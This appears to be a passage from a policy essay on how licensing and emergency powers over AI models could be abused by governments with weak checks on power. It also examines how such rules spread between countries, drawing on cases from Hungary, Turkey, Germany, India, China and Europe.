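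Hungary used minor rules in a similar way. In 2020 its media regulator refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of Orbán, over breaches such as late reports on its programme content. The station lost its frequency in February 2021 and moved online. The European Commission took Hungary to court, arguing that the refusal was disproportionate and discriminatory. Strict paperwork rules help a government that wants to punish its critics, because almost every company breaks a rule sometimes and officials can choose which breaches to punish.

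Turkey extended its broadcast licensing to online services in 2019. In February 2022 the regulator told the foreign news organisations Deutsche Welle and Voice of America to apply for licences for their websites. Both refused because they feared censorship, and a court in Ankara blocked the sites that June.

### What an AI licence could add

None of the research or cases above concerned a licence for AI models, so what follows is inference. Such a licence would let a government decide which hosted models its citizens may use. The government could refuse foreign developers, or never answer their applications, and order internet providers to block their services.

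States like Turkey can already block websites under ordinary law. Turkey blocked Wikipedia under an internet law from April 2017 to January 2020, and its Constitutional Court took more than two and a half years to rule against the ban. An AI licence would therefore expand such a state's blocking power less than it might seem. The larger change would be that officials could keep a new model off the market without finding a fault in it or issuing an order that someone could challenge.

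A licence could also set conditions on a model's output. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, after it generated insults about Erdoğan. People had already read those answers, whereas a licensing authority could require a developer to prevent such answers before launch, or to make the model give only the official number of deaths in custody. This would be easier to hide than closing a television channel, because most users would not notice that a chatbot had left out a fact.

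People also tell chatbots things they would not say in public. A licence could require a developer to store conversations inside the country and hand them to the police. El Salvador has already suspended the constitutional protection of private communications, so users there would have little legal defence.

Developers could refuse such conditions and leave, especially if the market is small. Determined users could disguise their location or download an open model. This would limit the government's control, but officials may not mind if a few experts escape it as long as most people use a licensed service.

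A state with weak courts and a weak parliament may have a genuine reason to fear a dangerous model. But if it has no frontier developer, it can only block foreign models within its borders, and attackers elsewhere could still use them. Under the expected-loss rule, the share of risk averted would be close to zero, while the chance of abuse would be much higher than in a country with strong courts. Licensing is easier to defend where the government controls the servers or the developer.

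### International limits

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency, do no more than the situation strictly requires, and tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture and freedom of thought.

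Freedom of expression is not among those protected rights, so Article 4 would not rule out an emergency ban on an AI model. A government might not need to invoke Article 4, because the treaty already allows restrictions on expression that are set out in law and necessary for national security.

The Siracusa Principles, non-binding guidance written by a group of legal experts in 1984, explain how to apply these rules. Under them, a government may not suspend rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". This is a problem for advocates of AI emergency powers, who want officials to act before a catastrophe. A test showing that a public model can already help someone build a weapon would come much closer to meeting the standard than a forecast about next year's models.

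The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wants parliaments to be able to end emergencies and courts to review emergency measures. In December 2016 it accepted that Turkey faced a real danger, but criticised the government for dismissing people by list, without giving individual reasons. Turkey held a constitutional referendum in April 2017, a month after the Commission warned that emergency rule was not a proper setting for one.

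Governments often ignore even the duty to notify. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 99 countries under a state of emergency in early May 2020. In April, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, complained that several governments were seriously restricting rights without formally reporting it. The committee can criticise a government but can't compel it to act. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has called for an end to El Salvador's state of exception, without success.

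International courts can issue binding judgments, but they work slowly and depend on governments to comply. In March 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had unlawfully detained two journalists, Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay, and that the state of emergency did not justify their detention. Turkey's Constitutional Court had reached a similar conclusion in January, but lower courts had refused to free the two men.

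Fines give a court more leverage, though not necessarily over the leader who broke the rules. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. Orbán let the fines accumulate until he lost office. Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) suggests that his successor could use the end of the emergency migration laws to help settle the dispute.

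## How AI licensing rules could spread between countries

A government that wants emergency powers over AI can invent its own rules or take them from abroad. Rules cross borders in at least four ways:

- obligation, when an international body requires its members to change their laws;
- imitation, when lawmakers respect another country's rule and adapt it;
- justification, when a government cites a foreign rule to defend something it wanted anyway;
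- dependence, when a country sees that another government can cut off technology it relies on, and responds with its own controls or its own technology.

After 2001, counter-terrorism laws spread largely because countries were obliged to adopt them. Later, some governments imitated a German law on social media and others used it as an excuse. No country has clearly copied another's AI licence yet. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made Europeans worry about depending on American models, but so far they have mostly responded with statements and proposals.

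### Resolution 1373 and counter-terrorism law

On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on all members. Earlier resolutions of this kind had usually dealt with one country or conflict. *The International Standardization of National Security Law* (Scheppele, 2010) explains that this one required every state to change its domestic law. States had to make terrorism a serious crime, freeze terrorists' money, deny them recruits and refuge, tighten border controls and share information.

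Compliance was unusually high. All 192 members of the UN sent at least one report to the committee that monitored the resolution. In 2003 its experts judged that 30 countries had fully complied, 60 had made good progress, 70 were willing but needed help, and only 20 were resisting. Even Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, passed a law much like those of Canada and Germany.

Governments had never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so the Security Council did not provide one and each state wrote its own. Ethiopia's 2009 law covered even acts that only risked damage to property or public services, if they were meant to coerce the government or intimidate part of the population, and it allowed the death penalty. Russia's 2006 law defined terrorism partly as an "ideology of violence" and banned the spread of terrorist ideas. Some countries reused old laws against subversion or communism,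 substituting the word "terrorism", according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, later criticised another Security Council resolution for leaving the same term undefined.

The resolution also weakened procedural rights. According to The American Prospect's *Global Patriot Act* (2011), it required states to block transactions by suspects without warning them or letting them challenge the decision afterwards. Governments froze the assets of people on Security Council lists without seeing the evidence, because the Council would not share it.

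In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that carried out these freezes because it violated property rights and the right to a fair procedure. The UK Supreme Court struck down similar British orders in 2010 because Parliament had not approved such a serious intrusion. The courts could limit how their own governments applied the Security Council's list, though they could not cancel it. The same international duty therefore gave governments the most freedom where domestic courts were weakest. The monitoring committee offered little protection at first, since its chairman said in 2002 that checking compliance with human rights law was outside its mandate.

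Governments passed antiterrorism laws partly out of obligation, but Ramraj notes in *Impossibility of global antiterrorism law* that they were also responding to American political pressure, and that many had their own reasons to fear terrorism or repress opponents. Those reasons don't easily explain why such different countries passed such similar laws within a few years. Scheppele compares the result to small children playing beside each other with the same toys, because the laws covered the same subjects but did not create a coordinated system.

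### The German social media law and its copies

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, applied to social networks with more than two million registered users. When a user complained, a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours and other unlawful content within seven days, or risk a fine of up to €50 million. The act made companies respond before a court had ruled, as fast procedures for AI would, although it was neither a licensing law nor an emergency law.

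*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) identified 13 countries, along with the EU, that had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules. A second report with the same title (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) found 11 more a year later. Justitia, the Danish think tank that published both reports, also counts Egypt in its 2020 summary of the same name. The table uses ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on internet and press freedom.

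| | Countries | Free | Partly free | Not free | Cited the German law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | 13 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Egypt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unclear |
| 2020 update | 11 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 4 | 12 | 9 | At least 13 |

Just over half of these countries referred to the German law, and nine of the 25 were unfree. Neither figure proves that Germany made any country less free. Many countries that never copied the law have the same ratings, and Mchangama and Fiss concede that some of the governments on their list might have tightened their rules anyway. In five of the 11 countries added in 2020, the rules resembled the German law in subject and content but had no direct link to it.

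France's 2019 bill on online hatred, for example, imitated Germany's NetzDG, citing it in the preface and setting the same 24-hour deadline. According to *The NetzDG and the Avia Law* (2023), France's constitutional court struck the law down because its limits on free expression were not necessary, suitable or proportionate. France then passed a much weaker version.

Venezuela used Germany's NetzDG to justify its own law against hatred in 2017. A senior politician praised the German law before the legislature passed the Venezuelan one, which gave networks six hours from publication to remove posts, instead of 24 hours from a complaint, and threatened users with 10 to 20 years in prison. The authorities later detained teenagers and journalists under it. In Russia, members of the ruling party submitted a bill that cited the German law less than two weeks after Germany adopted it. A Malaysian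 minister defended a law against fake news by saying that Germany had one too, although the NetzDG doesn't specifically cover fake news.

A government that sincerely imitates a law will usually keep some of its limits, while one that only wants an excuse can cite the law and leave the limits out. Germany's law relied on complaints from users and operated alongside independent courts, whereas Vietnam and Singapore let ministers order removals. So if a state with weak checks on government power cites an American or European AI law, it makes sense to first compare the two laws' limits, such as the trigger, the time limit and the right to appeal.

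### India's two weeks of AI permission

India had no obvious foreign example to follow when it briefly asked companies to get permission for AI models. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling social media and other platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before deploying "under-tested and unreliable" AI, according to *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024). Answers from Google's AI about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had just caused a row. The ministry also feared that unreliable models could threaten the integrity of elections, according to Business Standard's *MeitY's fresh advisory on AI does away with govt approval*.

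The advisory attracted so much criticism that a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that did not require permission. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), presumes the ministry was responding to industry concerns.

Nachiappan sees the reversal as evidence that the government is nimble. Reversing was certainly better than defending a bad rule for years. But the ministry had required permission for unreliable models without giving a clear test of which models were unreliable, and almost any chatbot makes mistakes. Public criticism ended the requirement before a court or parliament had to step in. A smaller industry, or one more afraid of its government, might not have objected so effectively.

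### China's registration rules and emergency planning

China required a form of approval almost three years before the American order. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, if the models can influence opinion or mobilise people. A model must uphold "core socialist values" and meet standards on discrimination, transparency and reliability, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Developers therefore must meet political and technical requirements in the same procedure.

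China has extended its emergency system to AI. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Guidelines published that September sort AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. They follow the four stages that China already uses for other disasters: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

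This is mostly planning, and the guidelines are weaker than a power to shut down a model. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, with little aimed at catastrophic risk. They recommend that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Foreign companies already publish such policies, and California requires them, so China would have examples to follow if it did so. But Zhang and colleagues also argue that other jurisdictions are reaching similar conclusions "independently", so a resemblance between two countries' rules doesn't necessarily mean that one copied the other.

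### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls that look more like the American order. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26. Exporters had to start registering transfers of all 40 immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this early registration requirement in previous revisions of the list.

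China's draft export curbs cover 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of some large models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. China's commerce ministry gave reasons that would be familiar to US officials, such as preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI "under human control".

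China may have copied the June order, but the reports cited here do not establish that it did. In roughly the month before early July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. By 21 July, The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) was relaying reports that officials were consulting companies on whether to let foreigners download model weights.

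But China had been moving this way for some time. It added algorithms to its export-control list in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. In April 2026, two months before the order against Anthropic, it told Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, and it tightened its rules on overseas technology deals the next month, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. Officials also feared that Mythos, an American model, could find software weaknesses for use against China, and they would have feared this even if Lutnick had never sent his letter.

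In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer a domestic explanation. They argue that China encourages growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American companies in the summer of 2026, so this theory would have predicted stricter rules that autumn whatever the United States did.

The two governments also chose different methods. America's June order stopped foreigners from using hosted models. China's draft restricts transfers of weights and other core technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Commerce struggled to decide whether a customer who uses a hosted model has received an export, but China's draft mostly doesn't treat such use as one. The American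 order may have made controls easier to defend in Beijing, but China probably didn't get the idea from it.

### European reactions to the June order

Europe lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of US export controls that it had no part in deciding. Two days later, the European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also called the episode another illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers.

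The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Fable or Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts and credible threats in trade policy. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks enough large data centres and power stations.

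None of these proposals is a licensing rule, but they could lead to one, because a country that builds its own frontier models has domestic models to license and shut down. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that countries now have a strong incentive to develop frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. The October draft gives countries that choose Chinese models a second reason to worry about being cut off.

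Businesses seem less alarmed than governments. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, most European firms still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty, and the EU depends on outside suppliers for more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. An 18-day suspension was probably too short to change many purchasing decisions, though a second one might change more.

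### Treaties that would require licensing at home

No international agreement yet requires states to license frontier models. ControlAI's outline is a template for national laws, but it shows what a treaty might require its members to adopt. It proposes turning existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators that could revoke licences, delete AI systems and prosecute developers. It doesn't mention courts or explain how a regulator would stay independent in a country without independent judges.

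The countries likely to join include some with weak checks on government power. ControlAI builds on the commitments that 28 governments, including those of China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, made at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a new international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met its standards. Members could then refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. These restrictions would put economic pressure on governments to regulate. But if the standards covered only AI safety, a country with a strict regulator and no independent courts could easily be certified, perhaps more easily than one where a judge might overturn the regulator's decisions.

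The Security Council could also impose a duty on countries directly. In 2004, as in Resolution 1373, it required them to pass laws, this time against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A resolution on AI could pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it, which seems unlikely while each is trying to protect its own industry.

Any agreement could avoid some of the mistakes of 2001. It should define the activity that members must control, preferably large training runs, because a duty to stop "dangerous AI" would let each government decide what was dangerous. It should not cover a model's opinions or political answers. Only members with frontier developers or very large data centres need a licensing system, so the others could promise not to host unlicensed training. If an international body listed models for shutdown, it would have to share its evidence. Otherwise, courts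 might reject the orders, as the European Court of Justice rejected the asset freezes.

The hardest choice is whether to admit countries without independent courts to a licensing agreement. Requiring judicial review that works in practice would probably exclude China, and an agreement without China would leave out many of the leading open models. Admitting China based on technical inspections would do more for safety. But inspectors who can count chips can't easily tell whether an official refused a licence because a model was dangerous or because it criticised the president. An agreement that includes countries with weak checks on government power should therefore require as little domestic licensing as possible.

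### What would show that rules are spreading

A similar law in another country is weak evidence of copying, since two governments facing the same technology may write similar laws independently. The table lists what to look for instead.

| Route | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A law passed after an agreement | States with no frontier industry pass the required law by the deadline |
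| Imitation | Similar aims | Copied wording, arbitrary numbers or mistakes |
| Justification | Officials cite a foreign rule | A stalled proposal passes after they cite it |
| Dependence | Speeches about sovereignty | Dependent countries act, while similar countries with their own models do not |

The Chinese draft might have copied its training threshold from American texts. Shivam reports that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in Biden's executive order, S. 5616 and H.R. 9925. But 10^26 is a round number close to the size of the largest training runs, so Chinese officials could easily have chosen it themselves. They also added a parameter count and a leaderboard ranking, which none of those American texts use.

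If a ministry had drafted a proposal before June 2026, the American order can't have inspired it, though it may have made the final version stricter. Internal documents and interviews with the people who wrote the law would help show whether the order inspired it or only made it stricter. So would comparing a country's proposals before and after June with those of a similar country that never used Anthropic's models.

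Foreign precedents probably matter least in the harshest autocracies, where governments don't need anyone's permission, as with China's 2023 rules. Precedents may matter more where the government still has to persuade judges, journalists or voters. Nearly half of the countries counted as following Germany's NetzDG law were only partly free, and in such places "Germany does it too" can be a useful argument.

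The clearest sign that the June order had spread would be another government privately ordering one company to cut off a hosted model for all foreigners, and citing the American case in its defence. China could also add API access to its final export list, after leaving it out of the draft. This would be much closer to the American order than anything China has proposed so far, but investigators would still have to rule out a domestic reason for it.
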